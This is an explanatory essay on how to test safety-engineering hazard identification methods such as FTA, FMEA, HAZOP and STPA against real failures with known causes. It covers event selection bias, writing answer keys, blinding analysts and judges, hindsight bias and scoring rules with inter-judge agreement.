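# Testing hazard identification methods against real failures with known causes

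## What it means to test a method on a known failure

In safety engineering, hazard identification means trying to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call it the first and most crucial step in any risk assessment. Engineers use set procedures for it, including fault tree analysis (FTA), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In a known-failure test of such a procedure, the organisers pick a system whose failure investigators have already explained, give the design documents to analysts, and check whether the analysts' findings include the established cause. The test is blind if the analysts do not know what happened.

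Such a test is most useful to buyers and regulators. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) buys dangerous equipment, and its hazard identification procedure, *SMP05* (2007), asks for "all credible hazards and accidents" over the life of a system. If a contractor submits a log of forty hazards, MOD can check that all forty are real, but it has no obvious way to tell whether the log is missing another, possibly one that will kill somebody. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has a similar problem at chemical sites. HSE's *Review of Hazard Identification Techniques* (2005) examined the strengths and shortcomings of the techniques commonly used there so that HSE could advise its own staff.

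### Hazards, events and causes

An invented system will help explain the vocabulary. A pump fills a tank with acid, and a level sensor reports how full the tank is. A controller starts the pump when the level is low and stops it when the level is high. An operator can also run the pump by hand.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm or another unacceptable loss under unfavourable conditions. For example, "acid outside the tank" is a hazard even when the building is empty. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines hazards in terms of worst-case surroundings, so a nuclear plant's release of radioactive material is a hazard regardless of wind direction.

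A failure event is a specific occurrence, such as an acid overflow that burned a technician. Its causal factors are the conditions and actions that contributed to it. In this example, they might be that a sensor had stuck, the operator had muted an alarm that went off every night, and a manager had lengthened the interval between sensor checks. The root cause is whichever of these factors an investigation names as the basic explanation. An investigation may name more than one, and two competent investigations of the same event could name different ones.

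A failure event can occur even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used descent engines to slow its fall. Its software had to cut the engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software was already running when the legs unfolded because its designers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a touchdown and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

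Practitioners often confuse hazards with causal factors. Leveson and Thomas list "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" among the things people wrongly record as hazards. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, met the same problem when they compared the hazard logs of two companies competing for one MOD contract. One log had "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level", and arguably one of these was a hazard and the other a cause. The difficulty of a known-failure test depends on whether a method must find the hazard or its causes. Almost anyone who looks at the acid tank will write down that it might overflow, so if that earns full marks, every method will look excellent. Tracing the overflow back to the stuck sensor and the muted alarm is harder.

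### Four methods, one tank

Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works down to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* allows these smaller events to be hardware failures, human errors or software errors. Suppose the top event is an overflow. The pump's relay may stick closed (R), the sensor may read low (S), or the controller may fail to send the stop command (C). With a plus sign for "or" and a multiplication sign for "and", overflow = R + S + C. Then add a separate float switch that cuts the pump's power when the tank is full, and write F for the failure of that switch. Overflow becomes (R + S + C) × F = RF + SF + CF. Each pair is a minimal cut set, a group of events just large enough to cause the top event. If every failure has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in a year, independently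 of the others, adding the switch reduces the chance of an overflow from about 3 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, points out that engineers cannot assign such probabilities to software, because it is deterministic, so they use the tree only for its logic. The method also doesn't help engineers choose the top event, so they have to think of the overflow before they can analyse it.

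FMEA works in the opposite direction, from the parts up. In a design FMEA, the analysts list how each component can fail and what follows. One row for the tank might list a level sensor whose output freezes at its last value, so that the controller keeps the pump running and the tank overflows. A functional FMEA does the same for each function the system has to perform. For the function "stop filling when full", the system might not stop, might stop late, or might stop when the tank is half empty and leave the downstream process without acid. Teikari notes that analysts usually have to work at this level for software because they do not know the internals of the program blocks. The worksheet does not help analysts think of failure modes, so the results depend a good deal on how well they know the equipment.

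In a HAZOP, a team goes through the design section by section and pairs guide words with physical quantities. Combining "more" with "level" gives the overflow. Combining "reverse" with "flow" gives acid siphoning back through the stopped pump into the supply line, which the other tables might easily have lacked. For each deviation, the team records causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends changes where the safeguards seem weak. Teikari says a HAZOP typically takes several weeks.

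STPA treats safety as a matter of control. The analysts name the losses and hazards, then draw the system as a set of controllers with their commands and feedback (here the operator, the automatic controller, the pump and the sensor). For each command, they ask when it would be hazardous to omit it, to give it in the wrong situation, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it too long or stop it too soon. "Controller does not command stop when the tank is nearly full" is a hazardous control action, which the handbook calls an "unsafe control action". The analysts then write scenarios that would explain it. In one, the operator switches to manual, half fills the tank to test the pump, and switches back. The controller resumes from the level it stored before the test, so it keeps pumping even though nothing has failed.

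A HAZOP team could also find that scenario while discussing "more level", and a fault tree can include it if the analyst thinks of it. Analysts doing a design FMEA are less likely to find it, because no component malfunctions. One can therefore argue on paper that a method should lead analysts to a certain kind of cause, but whether it does has to be tested with real analysts and real documents.

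### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well a method's findings agree with the hazards that exist. Reliability is how well findings agree when different analysts, or the same analyst twice, apply one method to one system. Ten teams that all overlook the manual-mode scenario are perfectly reliable on that point even though they are wrong. Validity does depend loosely on reliability, because if two teams produce lists that barely overlap, at least one of them has missed many hazards or listed many that don't exist. A buyer who hires only one team cannot tell whether that team's list is accurate.

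Suokas's 1985 Finnish doctoral dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, was an early attempt to measure both. Some countries' laws had begun to let authorities require safety analyses, while critics increasingly objected that the analyses left out contributors to accidents. Empirical evaluations were still "quite uncommon". Suokas examined HAZOP and work safety analysis. To test reliability, parallel teams independently analysed the same object. Suokas then compared each method's findings with those of other methods, a measure the dissertation calls coverage, and finally with information on actual accidents.

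In the HAZOP results that Caseley and colleagues summarise, reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three studies, and fell as low as 50% when the comparison included deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and determining factors (standing pitfalls in the workplace). Coverage was 89%, and validity, measured against accident reports, was 71%. These two percentages have different denominators, so the gap between them is weak evidence on its own, but we would expect such a gap if the methods tend to miss some of the same things. In one case the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed much of the trouble to the search procedures, which are more like a heuristic than an algorithm because they prompt the analyst without guaranteeing that the search reaches every case. Time and money had limited the work, and Suokas offered the results only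 as a basis for further research.

Little further research followed. Three years later, *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) still found little scientific evaluation of the methods, and noted that critics therefore had no sound basis for their criticism either. In 2006, Caseley and colleagues knew of no published evidence that industry had used Suokas's measures.

### What to compare the findings with

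The easiest way to compare methods is to count what they find. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students in three groups apply FTA, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system, with each group using a different method on each system. They report a "recall" of 0.443 for STPA, 0.326 for FMEA and 0.231 for FTA. These figures are each method's share of all the safety requirements the students reported, so they add up to 1. They don't measure the share of the true requirements that each method found, and a method could score well by leading students to reword the same concern several times. The experimenters also counted distinct types of requirement (0.70 for STPA, 0.60 for FMEA, 0.30 for FTA), which is harder to inflate by repetition but still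 has no reference point outside the students' own lists. Counts like these, together with the time spent (116 minutes on average for STPA, 88 for FTA), can show how productive and varied an analysis is, but not whether its findings are true or include the important one.

When two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both missed. Caseley and colleagues borrowed this method, capture-recapture, from biologists, who tag some animals, release them, and estimate the whole population from the share of tagged animals in the next catch. At the midpoint of the assessment, the two contractors' logs held 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, which implied a total of 67.5 against 56 found. By the end, the logs held 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47, against 46 found. The estimated number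 of missed hazards had therefore fallen from 11.5 to about 1. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the estimate could serve as a predicted validity, but they acknowledge that the calculation assumes independent, unbiased searches and that easy hazards will turn up on both lists. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. A hazard that this combination never brings to mind would be missing from both logs and from the estimate, so the estimate is closer to a measure of reliability than of validity.

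Testers can instead compare findings with experts' judgements. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models this way, using 3,000 automotive hazard analyses that certified safety engineers had produced in industrial projects. Two other engineers reviewed each record, agreeing about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Another language model then graded the answers against the engineers' text. The best score for identifying the causal chain behind each hazardous event was 0.200 out of 1. Comparing answers with experts' analyses lets testers grade thousands of cases, far more than most collections of accidents could supply. But the grading treats the experts' analyses as correct, so a model loses marks for naming a cause they overlooked and gains marks for repeating their oversight. A score of 0.200 could therefore in principle reflect bad answers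 or merely different ones. Every case also began from the same stated malfunction, unintended drive force, so the models never had to identify what could malfunction in the car.

Much of the published evidence for STPA comes from comparing its results with those of an earlier analysis. Teikari describes a study by Song, who applied STPA to a shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant that already had an FMEA. Song found more hazards, failure modes and causal factors than the FMEA had, but none of the additions was particularly significant. A joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Japan's space agency compared STPA with existing fault trees for an unmanned cargo spacecraft. The STPA results included every cause in the fault trees and others, such as delayed commands, that the trees lacked. Other methods have been compared in a similar way. *A comparison of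 automatic fault tree construction with hazard and operability study*, by Suokas and Karvonen, compares manual HAZOPs with computer-built fault trees for a black liquor feeding system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies with no structured method run a small STPA pilot and compare the hazards it identifies with those their current techniques identify.

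Such comparisons show where two analyses differ, but not which of the extra findings matter or what both analyses missed. The second analyst may also have the advantage of having read the first analysis. Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every causal scenario that the traditional methods did and many more. Leveson developed STPA, and Teikari, though favourable to it, wanted more applications that did not involve Leveson or Leveson's students.

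The remaining option is to test methods against real events. *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) used incidents from Finnish process plants. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, compared methods on a nuclear plant design and included an accident its analysts did not know about. An event shows that a hazard was real without relying on anyone's opinion, so if analysts had adequate documents and still missed the cause, they missed a real hazard. Finding the cause tells us less about a method, because an event shows only one of many routes to harm. Caseley and colleagues remark that a system's accidents may not have revealed all its hazards even by the time it goes out of service. For the same reason, events cannot identify false alarms, which are findings that describe no real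 way for the system to cause harm. A finding that matches no event may be a false alarm, or it may describe an accident that has not happened yet.

### Why such tests are rare

When a hazard analysis prevents an accident, it also removes the evidence that the accident would have happened. If an analyst spots the manual-mode scenario while the acid tank is still being designed, an engineer changes the program so that the controller takes a fresh reading, and no acid spills, so nobody can prove that the analyst was right. Similarly, in the MOD comparison, the ministry told the winning contractor about its potential omissions, as it should have, and so lost the chance to learn which of them would have led to accidents.

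This also skews the events that remain. Accident records tend to contain hazards that earlier analysts missed, along with those they found but the owners accepted. If a plant's designers used HAZOP, its later accidents over-represent the hazards HAZOP missed, which gives a new method tested on them an advantage unrelated to its merits.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Caseley and colleagues could describe the equipment they studied only as a medium-sized purchase for a mobile land platform. Vehicle identifiers, project names, supplier identifiers and precise locations had to be removed from Wu and colleagues' records before release. A statistical benchmark can still use such records, but a known-failure test needs detailed design documents and a frank account of the cause for the same system. A company that may be facing a lawsuit may be reluctant to share these.

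The work is also slow. Accident data often become available only towards the end of a system's life, and a proper comparison then needs several teams, each of which may spend weeks on its analysis. The MOD had two teams on one system only because two companies were bidding for the contract, and Caseley and colleagues regard that as a luxury other buyers may not have.

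## Choosing the events, recording their causes and keeping the analysts blind

The organisers of a known-failure test make most of the choices that decide its result before any analyst opens a document. They choose the events, write down the causes, assemble the information packet (the design documents and other material the analysts will get), and then recruit analysts and judges. These steps are best done in that order. For instance, organisers who write down the causes after reading the analysts' findings will find it hard not to match the wording of those findings.

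### Where to find events

Regulators' reports usually give the most thorough account of an event's cause, because regulators' investigators can demand documents and question witnesses. But the reports are public, so an experienced analyst may have read them, and a language model used as an analyst may have been trained on them. The reports also mostly cover events serious enough for a regulator to investigate.

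A company's own records include smaller events, and the company has the drawings and specifications that a regulator's report may only summarise. However, it may prefer to blame an operator who has left rather than a design it still sells. Incident databases can supply hundreds of events, enough for a meaningful hit rate, but an entry is often one paragraph with a cause chosen from a list, and it rarely includes the design documents. For a small test, the best choice is probably an event that a company investigated with outside help and never publicised.

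The organisers also need events with well-established causes. The evidence is good if a recorder captured the sequence, if someone reproduced the failure on the same equipment, or if the failures stopped when engineers removed one factor and changed nothing else. Some famous events lack such evidence. NASA received no data from the Mars Polar Lander during its descent, so an early engine shutdown is only the most probable explanation of the loss. If the official explanation of an event is wrong, teams lose marks for missing something that didn't cause the failure.

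### How the choice of events can decide the result

Suppose a plant has 100 possible causes of a serious accident. FMEA and HAZOP would each find 80 of them, and the causes that one method misses are neither easier nor harder than average for the other to find. The designers used FMEA and fixed everything it found, so the plant's accidents all come from the remaining 20 causes. A tester who collects those accidents will see that the FMEA identified none of the 20 causes, while a HAZOP team working blind finds about 16. HAZOP looks far better, even though the example assumes the two methods are equally good. If the designers had used HAZOP instead, FMEA would have looked better by the same margin.

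The gap is smaller if the owners knew about some hazards and accepted them. If they had left 20 of the 80 known causes in place, 40 causes would remain. The FMEA had named 20 of those, and a HAZOP team would find about 32. A new FMEA team would also catch some of what the old one missed, so the organisers should have new teams apply both methods instead of scoring the original analysis. This would reduce the bias but not remove it, because the new FMEA team will probably miss many of the same things.

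Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes exercises that selected systems in this way. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applied STPA to descriptions of real control systems. Each system had flaws that professional teams using standard techniques had overlooked, and the flaws had led to at least one event. The staff did not know this, and every group identified real flaws. This is decent evidence that people new to STPA can use it to find things that specialists missed. It doesn't show that STPA is better than the standard techniques, which could not do well on systems chosen from among their failures. Nobody gave the same descriptions to a new FMEA team, which might also have found the flaws. The project aimed to learn whether NRC staff could use STPA, not to compare it with other methods.

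Machine-learning researchers sometimes make a test harder in a similar way, by removing the questions that one model, called the adversary, finds easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that the results depend heavily on which model is used as the adversary, and that the test can be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained base. If the same is true of hazard identification, choosing events that an FMEA missed would also be unfair to other methods that work through a list of parts. On two of the question sets, the strongest filtering also left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change their ranking. The ranking from a known-failure test with five events is at least as easy to change.

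Famous accidents can introduce a similar bias. *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop* (Thomas, 2015), a set of slides for teaching STPA, uses the Mars Polar Lander and the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused navigation software from the slower Ariane 4. In both cases the software worked as designed. These are good teaching examples partly because their causes are so hard to capture in a list of component failures, and a test made up only of such events would favour STPA. Anyone who has taken the course would also recognise them.

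The organisers can avoid much of this by choosing events with a rule that ignores the cause, such as every spill above 100 litres at one company's sites between two dates. They should also record which methods the original designers used, and report hit rates separately for systems designed with FMEA, with HAZOP and with no formal analysis. The last group gives the most neutral comparison, although it probably contains many old or simple systems. If every available event comes from a plant designed with FMEA, the organisers can still compare HAZOP with STPA.

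### Why "the root cause" depends on where the investigation stops

An investigator can always ask "why?" once more. The tank overflowed because the pump kept running. The pump kept running because the controller had the wrong level, and that happened because a programmer had not thought about manual operation, perhaps because the specification left it out. Rasmussen argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule" for when to end the analysis. A lawyer might stop at the person who broke a rule, and an engineer at the part that needs redesigning. Hollnagel and Macleod go further in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, calling the determination of a cause a psychological and social process that is never completely free of bias.

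Leveson and Thomas think the search for a single root cause does harm. In slides that credit Leveson with the argument, Thomas calls the habit "root cause seduction" and gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose cargo door blew out in flight in 1972. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and severed the control cables running along it, but the pilot landed the plane and nobody died. Thomas asks whether to blame the baggage handler, the pilot, the technology or the manufacturer, and what to change in each case. Someone who blames the baggage handler will probably retrain baggage handlers and leave the door and the floor alone. According to Leveson and Thomas, believing in one root cause gives people an illusion of control. They tend to settle on an operator's error or a broken part and ignore management and design, so they fix symptoms and the same accident keeps happening. According to the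 teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, which draw on Leveson's approach, operator error, flawed management decisions and flaws in the physical design are almost always present together.

Other investigators keep the term "root cause" but define it more narrowly. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a handbook chapter on investigating failures, first uses counterfactual reasoning to separate causal factors from background. A factor is causal if the event would not have happened without it. The chapter then distinguishes root causes, which threaten future safety, from causal factors that belong to the one incident. For example, an operator muting an alarm on a particular night is a causal factor, while an alarm that goes off every night for no reason is a root cause. An event can have several root causes in this sense, so the definition avoids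 much of Leveson and Thomas's objection, which is mainly to stopping early and naming only one cause.

A tester can leave the dispute unsettled, because a list of causal factors can include whatever the investigators called the root cause. But the choice of answer key affects which method wins. A key that names one broken part favors FMEA, and a long list that includes design and management decisions favors STPA, so Leveson and Thomas have an interest in the longer list even if they are right about it. The investigation method can also favor STPA. CAST, the accident analysis method in the MIT notes, uses the same control model, so an answer key taken from a CAST investigation will already be full of missing feedback and unsuitable commands, which is what STPA analysts write down. It would be fairer to use investigators with no tie to any method in the test.

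### Writing the answer key

Suppose that one night the operator of the acid tank tests a repaired pump in manual mode and switches back to automatic, and the controller keeps filling the tank based on an out-of-date level, as in the STPA scenario. The repair crew has left the float switch bypassed, and nothing on the panel shows this. The operator has muted the high-level alarm because it sounds during most normal fillings, and managers have twice postponed a review of such alarms. The tank overflows and the acid burns a technician. The company's investigators name the operator's failure to check the level before switching back as the one root cause.

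Suppose two teams had analysed the design a year earlier. The first wrote "operator error when changing modes". The second wrote that the controller would use an out-of-date level after manual operation, and that nobody could tell from the panel whether the float switch was bypassed. If the answer key contains only the investigators' root cause, the first team scores 100% and the second scores zero. Yet the company could do little with "operator error" except remind operators to be careful, whereas acting on either of the second team's findings would probably have prevented the burn. If the key instead lists five causal factors, the second team gets credit for two of them.

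A list brings its own problem, which is how specific to make the entries.

| Too broad | Usable | Too narrow | Could analysts find it in the design documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software error | The controller does not take a fresh level reading when it returns to automatic | The controller resumes from a stored level of 8% after a pump test | Yes, in the software specification |
| Safety device fails | A crew can leave the float switch bypassed with no sign of it on the panel | A crew leaves the bypass on after replacing a pump seal | Yes, in the wiring and panel drawings |
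| Alarm ignored | The high-level alarm sounds during normal filling, so operators mute it | The night operator mutes the alarm at 2:10 | Partly, from the alarm setting |
| Operator error | The operator returns to automatic without checking the real level | The operator returns to automatic after looking only at the pump | Only if the packet includes operating procedures |
| Poor management | Managers do not review alarms that sound too often | Managers cancel the March and June reviews | No |

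An engineer can tell from a usable entry what to change, and the entry doesn't depend on incidental details of the accident, such as its date. It normally includes who or what acts, what they do or fail to do, and in what circumstances. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) lists a finding this specific from the blind test of STPA on a nuclear coolant injection controller, which was that a broken or misaligned switch could enable the controller while the steam valve was still closed.

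The organisers also need their own stop rule, because a list of factors can grow as easily as a chain of whys. Thomas's list for the Mars Polar Lander begins with the touchdown sensors, the software and its requirements, and continues through testing, engineering reviews, communication and time pressure to NASA's culture of "Faster, Better, Cheaper". An analyst working from drawings could not have found the last of these. A reasonable rule is to include a factor if the investigation has evidence for it and the event would probably not have happened without it, and then to mark whether the packet contains enough information to find it. Organisers should keep the factors that analysts could not have found, since readers need to know how much of the accident lay outside the test. They should merge two entries if one design change would remove both, because otherwise a team gets credit twice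 for one insight.

Two people should each write a key independently, using the investigation report, then compare their versions and record their disagreements. If they cannot agree on half the entries, the cause is probably not well enough established to use. They should fix and date the final version before the analysts start.

### Why not just ask whether the method would have found it?

With a key and a set of design documents ready, the test still needs analysts. Someone who knows the method could go through the key and judge whether the method would have found each cause, but that person would already know what happened. Their review would take an afternoon, while a HAZOP takes weeks.

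Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some were not told the result, while others read a final sentence reporting one of the four outcomes as fact. In most cases this report was false. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. One group that had not been told the result gave the Gurkhas a 21% chance of winning, while students wrongly told that the Gurkhas had won gave them 38%. Reports changed estimates more when the outcome had seemed less likely beforehand. This is a problem when judging accident causes, because many of them seem unlikely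 until they happen.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts looked important. One sentence in the account said the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated its relevance 4.3 if they didn't know the result, 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Similarly, a line about stored levels on page 212 of a software specification will stand out to a reader who knows about the overflow.

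Asking people to set their knowledge aside did not significantly reduce the gap. It was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and 8.7 points when he asked others to guess how uninformed students had answered. An expert who promises to disregard the accident will probably do no better.

Fischhoff compares reasoning back from an outcome to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the places where one might have got lost. A HAZOP with 40 sections and 12 deviations for each would require 480 discussions. Someone who starts from the overflow would go straight to "more level" at the acid tank and find a worksheet column where the cause could be recorded. A real team would reach that deviation on the sixth afternoon, after 300 others, with perhaps ten minutes to discuss it and no sign that it matters.

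The participants in these experiments were students who judged historical episodes and therapy cases, so the figure of about ten points does not carry over to engineers. Fischhoff also accepts that people can properly learn from an outcome, so a higher estimate is not always a mistake. That does not justify the shortcut, because the original analysts had no outcome to learn from. A later review, *Hindsight Bias* (2012), traces the effect to several sources: people recall the information that fits what they now know, they mistake an outcome that is easy to understand for one that was likely, and they want the world to be orderly. These seem as likely to affect engineers as students. The review adds that hindsight tends to focus people on one causal explanation and away from other reasonable ones, which is another reason to have two people write the answer key.

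Knowing the cause can also bias an analyst against the method. A critic of FMEA may find it just as obvious that FMEA would have missed the cause. A desk exercise is still an easy way to find what a method leaves out. A design FMEA, for example, has no place for events in which no component malfunctions.

### Keeping the answer out of the information packet

The organisers should choose a date before the event and include only documents that existed by then. Later versions of the tank's software specification will require the controller to take a fresh reading when it leaves manual mode, and that added requirement could reveal the cause to the analysts. To keep the comparison fair, the analysts should also have whatever information the original designers had, including any maintenance records.

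Original documents are realistic, but they are long and full of names that analysts could search for. A rewritten description is shorter and easier to disguise, but an author who knows the cause may describe the component involved, such as a mode switch, at length and everything else briefly, as Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest. If the organisers want a summary, they should have it written by a technical writer who doesn't know of the accident. Someone who knows the cause should then check only that the summary includes the necessary facts.

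The scope of the packet can also give the answer away. If it covers only the mode switch and the stored level, the organisers have already done most of the analysis. The analysts should get the system that a design team would have analysed at the time, including the many parts that worked. Supplying the top event of a fault tree, such as "tank overflows", can also be a hint, and it gives the FTA team an advantage over the HAZOP team. The organisers can instead let every team choose its own unwanted outcomes, which tests more of the method, or give all the teams the same broad list (such as injury, release of acid and loss of production), which makes the results easier to compare.

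### Keeping the analysts and judges blind

In the weakest form of blinding, the analysts know that the system had an accident but not what it was. This gives them a reason to keep looking until they find something dramatic, which designers of a new plant don't particularly have. It is better if the analysts don't know whether anything happened. The organisers of the NRC exercises tried to achieve this by telling participants nothing about design problems or operating experience until they had finished. But the participants had seen case studies of real accidents, and the organisers then asked them to look for design flaws, so some of them may have guessed that something had happened.

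Adding systems with no known failure makes guessing harder. If three of six packets come from systems that have run for years without trouble, the analysts cannot assume that every system had an accident. This can double the cost of the test. A cheaper option is to use one large system in which only one of several subsystems failed. A finding about a trouble-free system is not necessarily a false alarm.

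A facilitator who knows what went wrong can give it away to the analysts, for example by asking whether they have finished with the mode switch. The NRC groups could question an expert facilitator about the STPA process, which is normal practice, and HAZOP teams have a leader too. It is safest to use a facilitator who is also blind. If none is available, the organisers can have the groups submit questions in writing and publish the replies. Afterwards, they should ask every analyst whether they recognised the system and what they think went wrong with it, and separately report the results of those who recognised it.

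Finally, the judges who compare findings with the answer key should not know which method produced each finding. This is difficult because terms like "unsafe control action" identify STPA and terms like "more level" identify HAZOP. An editor who doesn't know the key can rewrite all the findings as plain sentences. Some detail may get lost, so the organisers should keep the originals for anyone who wants to check.

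Judges have to know the cause to score the findings, so they can easily mistake a vague finding for a hit. Organisers can measure this by borrowing Fischhoff's false outcomes. They add a few plausible causes that played no part in the accident, without telling the judges which ones they are, and count how many findings the judges match to them. If the judges match a team's findings to the invented causes nearly as often as to the real ones, the team's hit rate is little evidence that it found the real causes.

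### A checklist for judging a published test

- Did analysts carry out the method, or did someone argue that it would have worked?
- How did the organisers choose the events? If they picked events that FMEA had missed, the test cannot show that another method is better than FMEA.
- Which method had the original designers used, and did a new team try it on the same documents?
- What is the evidence for the cause, and does any serious investigator dispute it?
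- Who wrote the answer key? Did they finish it before the analysis began, and do they have a stake in one of the methods?
- Would each entry in the key tell an engineer what to change?
- Which causal factors could the analysts have found from the packet, and which were out of reach?
- Does every document predate the event? If someone wrote a summary, did that person know the cause?
- How much of the system did the packet cover besides the part that failed?
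- Could the analysts or their facilitator have known about the event, and did anyone ask them afterwards?
- Did the analysts have reason to think that every system in the test had failed?
- Did the judges know which method each finding came from?
- Did the organisers publish the misses, and any events they dropped along the way?

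## Scoring what the analysts find

The judges have to compare the answer key with perhaps 80 sentences of findings from analysts who had never heard of the accident, so hardly any will repeat the key's wording. The judges need a matching rule, a written rule for when a finding counts as naming a causal factor in the key. The organisers should finalise this rule when they finalise the key, because the choice of rule can decide the result.

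### One finding, two scores

The answer key for the acid tank has four entries that analysts could have found, at least partly, in the documents: the out-of-date level, the hidden bypass of the float switch, the muted alarm and the operator's failure to check the tank. Suppose an analyst had written a year earlier, "After manual operation, the controller may keep filling because its stored level is out of date."

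A strict matching rule requires a finding to include the whole causal chain. This finding leaves out the float switch, the alarm and the operator, so the judges record a miss and the hit rate is 0%. A lenient rule requires only one factor from the chain, so the judges record a hit and the hit rate is 100%.

The rule can also change which method ranks higher. Suppose a HAZOP team and an STPA team each analyse ten systems that later failed. The HAZOP team names at least one factor for nine of the failures but the whole chain for only two. The STPA team names at least one factor for six and the whole chain for five. HAZOP ranks higher under the lenient rule, by 90% to 60%, but STPA ranks higher under the strict one, by 50% to 20%.

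The strict rule is too demanding, because a fresh level reading would have prevented the overflow even if nobody had thought about the alarm. Under the lenient rule, "operator error" can earn full marks. A reasonable compromise is to ask what an engineer would change after reading the finding, and count the finding as a hit if that change would probably have prevented the event.

Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) use a scale of this kind in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, which tests a group of language-model agents on 12 real incidents involving the software of driverless mining trucks. The agents diagnosed past failures rather than foreseeing new ones, but the judges still had to compare free text with a known cause. A hypothesis scores 5 if an engineer following it would write the actual fix, and 4 if it is incomplete but would still lead the engineer to the right place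 to make the fix. It scores 3 if it names only a contributing factor or the right subsystem, 2 if it names a plausible but wrong defect, and 1 if it is unrelated to the failure. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct.

Organisers can also report scores at several levels of strictness side by side. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sports to Safety*, showed AI models videos of sports accidents, cut off at the first visible sign of trouble, and asked whether there was any danger. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, signalled a hazard in 88% of the videos. It also named the right broad type of cause in 65%, and the direct cause in 40%. All three figures describe the same answers, so reporting only the first would give a much better impression of the model.

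The rule also has to specify whether judges may combine findings. A HAZOP team would probably record the stored level and the float switch in separate rows, several pages apart. If one finding must contain the whole chain, the HAZOP team can hardly ever score, while an STPA team can describe the whole chain in one scenario. It is fairer to apply a strict rule to each team's whole list of findings.

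Teams also split the same risk into different numbers of entries. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two lists of risks for a service that manages patients on the blood thinner warfarin. One group of staff used SWIFT, which is structured brainstorming with "what if" questions, and the other used a healthcare version of FMEA. The SWIFT group had one entry for a patient who doesn't know about an invitation, and the FMEA group had two, for different kinds of invitation. Potts and colleagues counted this as one matched risk for SWIFT and two for FMEA. In a known-failure test, each entry in the answer key should earn credit only once, however many findings match it.

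### Whether the judges agree

Usability researchers have a similar problem when they compare the faults that different evaluators find in a product. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* reviews studies of how far such evaluators agree, and only one of those studies defined when two statements described the same problem. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, Hornbaek and Frokjaer (2008) gave 52 novice evaluators the same descriptions and four techniques for matching them, and the choice of technique changed both how many problems the evaluators grouped together and which ones. One technique was to compare the solutions to the problems, which is close to asking what an engineer would change, so using that question as the matching rule doesn't remove the difficulty.

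Organisers can at least measure how far two judges agree. Suppose two judges each compare 100 findings with one entry in the key. Each accepts ten findings, but only five of these are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that both reject, which makes 90% agreement. This sounds good, but most of the findings plainly have nothing to do with the entry, so the judges would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

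κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the judges would agree if each accepted findings at random but at their usual rate. Here it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In the study by Potts and colleagues, the two judges' initial agreement had a kappa of 0.48. Both judges had noticed that some pairs matched only partly, such as "Unaware of patient transport needs" in one list and a failure to identify patients' special requirements in the other. They added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. Discussion produces a single set of scores, but it doesn't show that another pair of judges would reach the same ones, so organisers should also report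 the kappa from before the discussion.

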